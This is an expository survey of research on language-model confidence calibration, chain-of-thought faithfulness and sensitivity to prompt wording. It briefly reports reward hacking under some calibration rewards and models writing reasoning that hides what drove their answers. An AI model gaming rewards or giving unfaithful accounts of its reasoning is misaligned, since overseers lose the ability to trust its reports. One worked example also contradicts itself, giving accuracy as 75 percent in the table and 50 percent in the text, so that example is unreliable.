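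Confidence can still be useful for ranking even when it is too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave at least a 50 percent chance of settling. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.714. But *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that when six frontier models had to judge which answer a teenager had written, the confidence of five of them was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed widely and reliably between models, so it depended more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was right.

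An experimenter who knows the correct answers to some questions can use them to adjust the model's confidence. In tests by Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, this reduced the ECE of Llama 3.3 70B on SimpleQA from 68.1 to 1.5 percent. They also scored how useful the confidence was to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer. Never relying on the model scores zero, and confident errors lower the score the most. The adjustment raised Llama's score from −2.97 to 0.02, barely better than ignoring the model. This is unsurprising, since only 19.4 percent of its answers were right. Asking for three candidate answers raised the score to −0.25 without requiring any known answers.

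### Longer reasoning and better calibration

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models built on the same base. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042, against 0.129 for its ordinary counterpart, though the two were about equally accurate. The ordinary model put more than 80 percent of its answers into two confidence bins, around 85 and 95 percent.

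The team also cut the reasoning short at different points and recorded the model's answer and confidence each time. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning models reasoned for longer, but not in the other models. Much of the benefit came from considering alternatives and revising earlier steps. Telling a model to reason about its own confidence helped little.

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) forced a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to reason for longer on 270 questions. Without reasoning, its confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41 to 63 percent. On questions of fact, longer reasoning made the confidence more informative without making the answers more accurate.

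Podolak and Verma then gave only the reasoning to another model, GPT-4o-mini, and derived a confidence from its predictions of the answer. With long reasoning, this detected errors almost as well as the confidence DeepSeek stated, with an AUROC of 0.841 against 0.851. They conclude that the model has no hidden confidence to report and has to write out alternatives first. That goes further than the evidence, since a model may contain information it cannot put into words on request. The two confidences also correlated at only 0.57, so they often differed on which answers were doubtful.

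More reasoning does not always help. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort.

Reasoning models also use more hedging words, such as "maybe" and "wait", which a reader may take for real doubt. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared how decisive each reasoning step sounded with three estimates of the model's internal confidence, based on token probabilities, internal activations and repeated sampling. After reasoning training, the decisiveness of Qwen2.5 7B on graduate-level questions fell from 0.96 to 0.58. The token-probability estimate fell only from 0.91 to 0.82, and the activation-based estimate rose slightly. The trained model sounded much less certain than either estimate suggested.

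Prompts designed to make the wording match the internal confidence barely changed the match. But the three estimates disagreed about the same text. Decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities and only 0.10 with the one from sampling, so it is unclear which internal quantity the wording should match.

### SaySelf: learning to explain doubt

When a model gives different answers to the same question, the differences can show what it is unsure of. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SaySelf*, used this to train models to produce self-reflective rationales, short texts that explain the doubt. Their main experiments used Mistral 7B and had six steps:

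1. Ask the model each of 90,000 questions 100 times, with reasoning. The questions came from HotpotQA, where an answer usually requires combining several facts.
2. Group similar responses and keep one from each group. Discard the question if none of these is right.
3. Use the correct response as the answer to learn, and set its confidence by the size of its group. If the group contains 30 of the 100 responses, the confidence is 3 out of 10.
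4. Have GPT-4 compare the responses and summarise, in the first person, which facts the model is unsure of.
5. Fine-tune the model to write the reasoning and answer, then the rationale, then the confidence.
6. Apply reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with a high reward more likely. The reward is $1-2(a-c)^2$, with $a$ and $c$ as in the Brier score and confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

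One example concerns the founding year of the town where the Howard Centre is located. The centre is in Welwyn Garden City. The sampled responses placed it there (1920), in Letchworth (1903) or in Cambridge (1841). The trained model's rationale correctly identified the location as the source of doubt but favoured Letchworth.

SaySelf is a training method that uses a model's answers from multiple runs to teach it to give an answer, a rationale and a confidence level in a single run. A prompt that only asks the model to reflect doesn't change its parameters or show it what it would have answered in other runs.

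### A worked scoring rule

The reward in the last step of SaySelf is a version of the Brier score. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected score is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right. Xu and colleagues compared it with a simpler reward that adds the confidence for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 70 percent chance of being right:

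| Stated confidence | Expected reward, squared rule | Expected reward, simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At 70 percent, for instance, the squared rule gives $1-2(0.7\times0.3^2+0.3\times0.7^2)=0.58$. For any probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$1-2p(1-p)-2(c-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when $c=p$. The simple rule gives $(2p-1)c$ instead, so the best policy is to state 100 percent when the answer is more likely right than wrong, and zero when it is more likely wrong.

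On HotpotQA, the version of SaySelf trained with the simple rule had a calibration error of 0.613. It was wrong on about 63 percent of the questions, so this is close to the error it would have had if it had stated full confidence every time. The table below gives the calibration errors that Xu and colleagues report for the squared rule. Lower values are better. ParaRel tests facts in several wordings.

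| Method | HotpotQA | TruthfulQA | ParaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a confidence | 0.667 | 0.344 | 0.513 |
| SaySelf without rationales | 0.375 | 0.361 | 0.473 |
| SaySelf | 0.356 | 0.337 | 0.327 |

These results come from a small 2023 model, and the measure has a flaw. The paper calls it ECE, but the printed formula averages $|a-c|$ over single answers instead of comparing averages within bins. If an answer has a 70 percent chance of being right, the expected error is 0.42 for a stated confidence of 70 percent but only 0.30 for 100 percent. SaySelf answered 35.9 percent of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so by this formula it would have scored 0.359 by stating zero confidence every time. Average confidence on answerable and unanswerable questions is easier to interpret. It was 74 and 50 percent, a much larger difference than the 76 and 67 percent from simply asking the model for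 its confidence.

Later research combined a scoring rule with training on the answers themselves. Damani and colleagues gave a model one point for a right answer and subtracted the Brier score of its stated confidence. If the model honestly states its probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward. Some other proper rules, such as the logarithmic rule, lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer at 50 percent has an expected reward of $0.5-0.69=-0.19$, so the model would do better by deliberately giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) could use a logarithmic rule because it rewarded only the confidence in an answer the model had already given.

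On HotpotQA, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training that rewarded only right answers. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1 percent with the new reward and 63.0 percent with ordinary training. Much of the improvement in ECE, but not all of it, carried over to six datasets that the model had not trained on, where the average ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward.

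Finlay and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. They compared the first number with the share of runs that were right, and the second with whether that run was right. On maths problems, ECE was 52.5 percent lower than with the best method that used a single number. Such training needs questions with known answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that some reward schemes led to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its trainers did not intend.

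### Asking "Are you sure?"

A user who can't train the model can still ask it to check its answer. Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, tested this with GPT-3.5 on the 817-question multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. After each answer they asked "Are you sure?", up to ten times.

Accuracy fell from about 70 to about 45 percent after the first repetition and stayed low. The model changed a right answer to a wrong one in about 32.5 percent of cases, and a wrong answer to a right one in about 12.5 percent. In one case it correctly answered that Canada is independent of the UK, then apologised for the confusion and answered that Canada is part of the UK. ECE, here computed from token probabilities, rose from 0.17 to 0.30, so the model was also too confident in its new answers.

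Every reply to "Are you sure?" began with an apology. The researchers suspected that this led the model to change its answer, since an apology implies a mistake and the text after it has to be consistent with that. They tried two other follow-ups. Repeating the original question reduced the share of replies with an apology to 44 percent, and accuracy rose from 69.1 to 74.2 percent over the repetitions. Asking the model to collect relevant facts before answering again eliminated the apologies, and accuracy rose from 68.7 to 73.7 percent.

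Changing the wording of the review therefore turned a large loss into a small gain. The apologies probably don't fully explain the loss, because the follow-up that still produced many apologies did slightly better than the one that produced none. "Are you sure?" may also suggest to the model that the user disagrees, a kind of pressure that has its own effects. The experiment used one model from 2023, so current models may not show a drop of the same size.

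Asking the model to review its answer and give only a confidence doesn't change the answer, but this method is no more dependable. When Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues asked for the confidence in a separate step, GPT-4o-mini's usefulness score on SimpleQA improved from −3.86 to −0.94, the score of Microsoft's Phi-4 hardly changed, and Grok-3 Mini's got slightly worse.

### Whether the reasons explain the verdict

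A rationale is faithful if it describes what led to the verdict. A plausible rationale can be unfaithful even when every sentence in it is true. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers reordered the answer options in a way that biased models towards one of them. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that option, but their reasoning never mentioned the order. When the favoured option was wrong, they still wrote detailed arguments for it.

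The same thing can happen without a planted bias. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) uses 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where answering Yes to both or No to both is a contradiction. When asked about the Ajay River in India and a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered No to both questions. For one, it correctly reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere, but for the other it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places so far apart.

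The team sampled ten answers to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was much less accurate on one question than on the other and its errors matched a general lean towards Yes or No on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.5 percent of pairs. Reasoning models had much lower rates, with 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. With a much longer budget, Claude's rate rose slightly, partly because it invented reasons for answers it had previously declined to give. Low rates on this test do not prove that the reasoning is faithful, since a model can be consistent and still omit what led to its answer. Some contradictions may also occur because a different wording leads the model to recall different facts, not because its reasoning is unfaithful.

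Cox and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote any reasoning. On three of their four tasks, the probe's AUROC was above 0.9 for nearly every model. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, it was 0.69 to 0.88. They then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model was writing. This often reversed the answer, and the reasoning changed to support the new one. In one case, the model justified its new answer by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

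Even when a model seems to have an answer before it reasons, the reasoning can still change that answer. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20 percent of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. The models did not need their own reasoning to answer questions about anachronisms, but replacing it with a misleading argument changed more than half of those answers in every model.

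In newer models, the role of reasoning depends on how the models were trained. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single steps from the reasoning of 16 frontier models. In general-purpose models, this changed the answer less than 18 percent of the time. In OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, removing a step changed the answer 74 to 88 percent of the time on five of six tasks. The low figures do not prove that the reasoning as a whole was irrelevant, because a removed step may only have repeated information from another step.

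A model can also decide on its answer early and still give a faithful rationale. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when they strongly favoured it initially, and that unfaithful reasoning was more common when their initial preference was weak. For example, a model that has firmly stored that Dante was born in Florence may settle on Yes immediately when asked whether he was, and then give the fact that led to that answer.

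Self-reflective rationales raise the same question. On HotpotQA, GPT-4 gave SaySelf's rationales 8.3 out of 10 for how well they matched the disagreements among the model's sampled answers, and gave rationales from a simple prompt 6.5. These ratings measure how well a rationale describes the variation among answers, not whether it identifies the cause. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that if the sampled reasoning is unfaithful, the rationales they derive from it may be too. A rationale is still useful as a list of claims to check. For example, a reader can look up whether Dante was baptised in Florence, even if that claim played no part in the model's verdict.

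## Rewording the question without changing its meaning

"Was Dante born in Florence?" and "Is Florence the city where Dante was born?" mean the same thing, so a model that has learned the answer should answer both the same way. Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answers or scores when the prompt changes but the question's meaning does not. It matters most to someone who asks only once, because they never see how the model would have answered a different wording.

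### Paraphrases and changes of format

A paraphrase asks the same question in different words, while a change of format keeps the words but presents them differently, for example by labelling the options 1 to 4 instead of A to D. Negating the statement or hinting at an opinion changes what the prompt asks or implies. Reordering the options has separate effects.

Whether a paraphrase has kept the meaning is hard to verify. Researchers usually have a language model write the paraphrases, then filter out those that seem to change the meaning. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, warn against filtering by numerical similarity, because "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can score as very similar. They keep a paraphrase only if a model trained to recognise logical implication classifies each version as implying the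 other. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, use the same kind of filter. When people checked about 1,250 of their pairs, agreement that both versions asked exactly the same thing was 92 to 98 percent, depending on the dataset. So even with careful filtering, a few answers may change because the paraphrase changed the question's meaning.

Some studies use the term more loosely. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, tested ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions and found that instructions with higher average scores had less variable scores. But their variants included typing errors, deliberate ambiguity and unrelated background, which can make a task harder. Scores close to the maximum of 100 also have little room to vary.

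### Three measures of sensitivity

The spread of accuracy is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across $n$ templates:

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(A_i-\bar A)^2}$$

Here $A_i$ is the accuracy with template $i$ and $\bar A$ is the average. Item-by-item agreement is the share of questions that get the same answer in every wording. The stability of rankings concerns several models at once. An experimenter ranks $K$ models by accuracy under each of two templates and computes Spearman's rank correlation, where $d_k$ is the difference between the two ranks of model $k$:

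$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means the order is the same, and −1 means it is reversed.

These measures can disagree. The table shows invented results for one model that answers four questions in three wordings.

| Question about the birthplace of | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dante | right | wrong | right |
| Petrarch | right | right | wrong |
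| Galileo | wrong | right | right |
| Machiavelli | right | right | right |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The model scores 50 percent with each wording, so the spread is zero and the model always ranks second. But only the question about Machiavelli gets the right answer in every wording. Rewording the questions therefore doesn't affect the choice between the two models, but it can affect whether someone who asks where Dante was born gets the right answer.

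Agreement also depends on what counts as the same answer. If a model places Dante's birth in Rome with one wording and in Venice with another, the answers differ but both are wrong, so a measure based on correctness counts them as agreeing. With Yes-or-No questions, comparing the answers and comparing their correctness give the same result. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a model can also give contradictory answers to an identical prompt. A test therefore has to separate this noise from the effect of wording, and greedy decoding largely removes the noise.

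### Early findings on format and framing

Early tests of BERT showed that a small change of wording could change the answer. Later research found that formatting could matter too. According to Faghih and colleagues, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar and colleagues, 2023) found that trivial formatting changes could shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Typical shifts were smaller.

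In *Assessing Factual Reliability of Large Language Model Knowledge*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) called a similar problem "accuracy instability". They tested 12 models on 931 facts about which country something is in, such as that the village of Cunter is in Switzerland. They presented each fact as a sentence to complete, a question to answer and a statement to judge true or false. Vicuna 7B correctly completed 34.9 percent of the sentences but correctly answered 73.3 percent of the questions. It correctly judged 91.2 percent of true statements and 85.7 percent of false ones.

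These framings are not quite equivalent. "Cunter is located in" could continue with the name of a valley, which would be correct but would not match the expected country, while a random guess on a true-or-false question has a 50 percent chance of being right. One small model, BLOOMZ-1b1, correctly judged 99.9 percent of the false statements but only 0.1 percent of the true ones. It evidently answered False to almost everything, so its results reflect a bias toward that answer rather than knowledge of geography.

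### The explanation from word statistics

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, attribute such effects to how models are trained. A model learns to predict the next word of internet text, so it learns from particular sequences of words, and two wordings of the same idea are different inputs. McCoy and colleagues predicted that accuracy would be higher when the task, the input and the correct answer are common in such text, even when frequency is logically irrelevant. For instance, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the hidden text was a probable sentence and 13 percent when it was improbable.

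Two of their experiments changed only how the prompt presented a problem. In one, GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers. Its accuracy was 46 percent when the prompt gave the numbers in digits, 39 percent in lowercase words, 35 percent in all capitals and 17 percent in alternating capitals, as in "tWo HuNdReD". Compared with digits, only the drop with alternating capitals was statistically significant.

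In the other experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32. The numbers were above 500 and not divisible by 10, so the models were less likely to have memorised the results. Both did better when the prompt mentioned that this formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, the context in which it usually appears. More surprisingly, both also improved when the prompt began with "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input", which adds no information.

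The last result fits the idea that models depend on word sequences, but the theory does not explain why that particular sentence should help. Familiar wording also does not reliably work better. When Yang and colleagues compared ways to choose prompts, choosing those with the most probable text did worse on average than choosing at random. McCoy and colleagues also left instruction tuning out of their analysis because it is much shorter than the training on next-word prediction. Yet instruction tuning often includes the same kind of task in many wordings, which should make a model less sensitive to wording.

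### Is prompt sensitivity an artifact of scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked whether sensitivity to wording came from the models or from the way researchers scored them. They tested seven models, including Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. The conventional scoring methods compared the probabilities of the answer options for multiple-choice questions and used fixed rules to extract the answers to open questions. They compared these methods with a third, in which they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and used it to judge whether the response matched the correct answer.

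On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the average accuracy was about 90 percent and the standard deviation was 0.005. The wording of the templates may explain the difference. One template includes an instruction to reply "I have chosen option [choice]", while another numbers the options and ends with "Response:". If a model is about to write "I have chosen", the probability it gives to a bare letter at that point is a poor measure of its choice. A judge avoids this problem because it reads the finished reply.

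The first two columns of figures below show the average rank correlation between templates for the same models under both methods. The last column shows the share of 50 questions that one model answered either correctly under all 12 templates or incorrectly under all 12, as judged by human raters.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge | Same correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
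| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | not available | 0.81 | 88% |

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity is largely an artifact of scoring, and several of their checks support this. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge gave nearly the same results. On MATH, where the rules recognise equivalent mathematical expressions, conventional scoring was as stable as the judge. The effect also appears in an older model, Llama 2 7B from 2023, where the judge reduced the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.02.

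But the ratings still vary somewhat with the template. Correctness was identical across all templates for 73 percent of questions overall and for only 52 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The other 27 percent of questions overall include any for which even one of the 12 templates changed the result, so between 2 and 14 percent of all answers differed in correctness from the more common result for their question. This is far less than a swing from 25 to 90 percent, but more than a standard deviation of 0.005 would suggest.

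Agreement can also be high because a model rarely answers correctly, and so has few right answers to lose when the wording changes. The model rated on SimpleQA was GPT-4.1-mini, which answered only 15.7 percent of its questions correctly in the tests by Faghih and colleagues. Rank correlation also depends on which models are compared, since rankings are more stable when some models are clearly better than others. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation is 0.90 with the three commercial models included, but only 0.50 among the four open ones.

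### Rewording the question itself

For multiple-choice questions, the 12 templates differed in their instructions, labels and requested form of the answer, but all of them included the question word for word. The results therefore provide little evidence about the effect of rewording the question itself.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, kept the instructions and options fixed and had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. Across 34 models, 15 to 30 percent of questions, depending on the benchmark, got more than one answer over the original wording and its five paraphrases. They took the most probable token as the answer, but because the answer format never changed, a mismatch between format and scoring is a less likely explanation here.

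Most models scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, 28 models did worse, five stayed about the same and one improved. The researchers suspect that some models had seen the original questions in training, which would be a simple case of relying on familiar word sequences. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation, was above 0.9 on every benchmark.

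Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on open questions, using the filtered paraphrases and greedy decoding. For each question, they compared the result for the original wording with the most common result across all wordings. The table, with all figures in percent, shows how much can change while accuracy stays stable.

| Model and test | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, most common result | Questions where the two differ | Questions with mixed results |
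|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 38.4 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 9.7 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9 | 16.9 | 23.1 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0 | 93.6 | 3.1 | 15.1 |

GPT-4o's answers to about 5 percent of the MATH-500 questions changed from right to wrong, and as many changed from wrong to right, so its overall accuracy stayed about the same.

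On SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, however, a response could also count as "not attempted", so some changes were only between a wrong answer and no answer. In an extreme case, Qwen3 1.7B's result changed on 21.8 percent of SimpleQA questions, although it answered only about 1 percent correctly with the original wording and fewer when each question was scored by its most common result. Almost none of those changes can therefore have involved a right answer.

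Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent, as were models that reasoned before answering, but neither size nor reasoning eliminated inconsistency. In Lunardi and colleagues' data, accuracy and consistency had a correlation of 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters. The correlation was −0.51 among smaller models, since a weak model can be consistent by repeating the same wrong option.

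Some models answered up to 30 percent more questions correctly in at least one wording than in the original wording alone. Faghih and colleagues interpret this to mean that the models contain knowledge they do not reliably retrieve. This is plausible for open questions, because a model is unlikely to guess an obscure name. But the measure would be almost worthless for true-or-false questions, because a model that guesses at random on each of six wordings is right at least once with probability $1-0.5^6$, or about 98 percent.

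Having the model write several paraphrases before answering increased the share of right answers on SimpleQA for six of seven models, though in some cases mainly because the model attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent of all questions, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from about 19 to 15 percent.

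### When the probability is the measurement

A judge can show that two replies mean the same thing, but it doesn't compare their truth scores. Suppose one template gives Yes a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.55. Under greedy decoding the answer is Yes both times, and a judge would rate the replies as equivalent. An experimenter who ranks statements by truth score or reads the probability as confidence gets two very different results. Replacing likelihood scoring with a judge doesn't remove the sensitivity to wording, because it discards the probability that the experimenter wanted to measure.

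Rewording the answer options changes their probabilities too. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores each option by its most probable paraphrase. In one English test with a model of about one billion parameters, this raised the average log-probability of wrong options by 1.79 and that of right options by 1.50, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points. In a Spanish test, right options gained slightly more than wrong ones (1.83 against 1.71), and accuracy rose by 4.0 points. Awkward phrasing of the options had therefore affected the original scores.

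Some of this sensitivity arises because the prompt doesn't specify the form of the answer. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) compared minimal prompts with full instructions that name the permitted labels. Full instructions gave higher accuracy, less variation and more suitable token probabilities. Adding examples to minimal prompts removed most of the sensitivity caused by missing instructions, about as well as calibration did. An experimenter who needs probabilities can therefore reduce the problem by naming the answer words in the prompt.

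The judge is itself a language model with a prompt, so its verdicts may also depend on wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two models choose the better of two responses under two equivalent sets of instructions. One model chose the same response under both sets for eight of ten questions, and the other did so for seven. Ten questions are very few, and choosing the better response is harder than the judge's task in Hua and colleagues' experiment, which was to compare an answer with a known one. Their judge agreed closely with the human raters overall, though less so on NarrativeQA, where the answers are free-form phrases about a story.

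### Changes behind an unchanged answer

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, examined what changes in a model's score when the template changes. They take the log-odds of the correct answer's token, $v=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and divide it into contributions from combinations of words in the question and options. To find these, they mask words and recompute the score. For two words $a$ and $b$, the joint contribution is

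$$I_{\{a,b\}}=v(a,b)-v(a)-v(b)+v(\varnothing)$$

where $v(a)$ is the score with only $a$ visible and $v(\varnothing)$ the score with both masked. In "He is a green hand", for instance, "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. If the score is 2.0 with both words, 0.5 with only "green", 0.7 with only "hand" and 0.4 with neither, the joint contribution is 1.2.

One test question asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The combined contribution of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61 on a normalised scale, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. In the cases examined where the answer stayed the same, 60 to 80 percent of the important contributions still changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

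Qin and colleagues used these changes to compute a sensitivity score for 50 open models. Sensitivity was lower in larger models, in instruction-tuned models and when the prompt contained examples. It was also generally lower in dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, than in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them.

The score can detect instability that doesn't show in the final answer, because contributions can change in opposite directions and leave the total almost the same. It is less clear how much this instability matters. Any score computed from masked words can be divided exactly into such contributions, so the exact match does not prove that the model processes the question in those combinations. Qin and colleagues offer better evidence in their finding that the largest 3 to 5 percent of the contributions reproduce the scores with little error.

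### Medical questions

Patients and doctors describe the same symptoms in different words, so researchers have tested prompt sensitivity on medical questions. Alkaeed and colleagues compared 16 open models, some specialised in medicine, on paraphrases that a clinician had audited. Medical training did not consistently make the answers more or less stable. Changes in a model's confidence were also only weakly related to changes in its answer.

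*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-4o-mini was asked about a newborn girl with a heart defect. The model chose option A with a stated confidence of 85, kept that answer for two paraphrases and switched to C for a third. The original question mentions a small jaw and a cleft palate, but the printed extract from the third paraphrase mentions only "distinct facial features", so the model may have switched because the paraphrase left out information, not just because the wording changed.

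*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports the familiar pattern for four systems that answer questions about images of tissue. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on their accuracy but changed 8 to 23 percent of their answers. Answers can be much more stable when the task is to find information in a text. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B gave answers with the same meaning to two wordings of a question in 97.9 percent of cases, but a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so in only 43.4 percent.

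A model can give the same answer however a question is worded and still be wrong. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) gave five small models medical questions in five styles, including plain language and an instruction to answer as a practising physician. Gemma 2 2B was the most consistent and had the lowest accuracy among the instruction-tuned models. It gave the same wrong answer in all five styles on 77 of 200 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam.

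The physician instruction lowered accuracy in every model, by up to 21.5 points. Part of this drop could be an artifact of the kind Hua and colleagues describe. Hariprasad limited replies to ten tokens and took the first standalone letter from A to D as the answer. A reply that begins "As a physician, I would" could run out of tokens before it names an option, and one that begins "A newborn with" could count as option A.

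### Open, multiple-choice and true-or-false versions

Changing the type of question is more than a paraphrase, because the model has to produce a different kind of answer even if the underlying problem is the same. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, gave five models 300 school maths problems as open questions, as multiple-choice questions with five options, and as true-or-false questions about a proposed answer. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were right, with separate true-or-false columns for correct and incorrect proposed answers.

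| Model | Open | Five options | Correct proposal | Incorrect proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 89.5 | 93.0 | 97.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.6 | 69.7 | 75.7 | 96.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3 | 66.7 | 73.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 58.7 | 54.3 | 98.3 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.0 | 11.7 | 47.7 | 37.0 |

True-or-false questions should be easier than open ones. A model that can solve a share $k$ of the problems and guesses on the rest should get $k+\frac{1-k}{2}$ of them right. For GPT-4o this predicts 96.0 percent, close to its average of 95.2 percent on the two kinds of proposal. For Gemma it predicts 79.3 percent, but its average is 54.2 percent, barely better than chance. Gemma accepted nearly every proposal, including those that contradicted answers it could often work out when asked an open question.

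The question's format affected the models' final answers more than it affected their reasoning. Human graders found GPT-3.5's reasoning correct on 78 to 81 percent of the maths problems in every column of the table, but its final answers were right 69.7 to 96.7 percent of the time. Some models picked True or False before they had solved the problem. When given a list of options, some worked out the right number but did not choose "Something else" when that number was not listed.

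The scoring method may again explain some of the low figures. A program searched the replies for the expected option or for the word True or False, and Llama 3.2 1B scored below chance in both formats even though its reasoning was correct on about half of the problems. But better scoring would not help when a model accepts almost every proposed answer, as Gemma did, because the model clearly answers True.

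## Negated questions, stated beliefs and pressure from the user

A model that accepts nearly every proposed answer, as Gemma 7B did, would contradict itself if also asked whether each answer was wrong. A consistent model should answer Yes to one question and No to the other, so the negated question is not a paraphrase of the original. A prompt can also ask about the same fact but add the user's opinion, or push the model towards an answer. The right reply is then less clear, and a changed answer is not always an error.

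### A statement and its negation

A question's polarity is whether it asks the model about a statement or its negation. People tend to agree with whatever a survey question asserts, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. One estimate of the effect is around 10 percent. A model trained on human writing might have learned the same tendency.

Suppose a model gives Yes a probability of 0.85 for "Is it true that Dante was born in Florence?" and 0.55 for "Is it true that Dante was not born in Florence?". If the first number were right, the second should be 0.15. The balanced truth score averages the probability of Yes to the statement, $p_+$, with the probability of No to its negation, $1-p_-$:

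$$B=\frac{p_+ + (1-p_-)}{2}=\frac{0.85+0.45}{2}=0.65$$

The excess of Yes is the amount by which the two Yes probabilities together exceed one:

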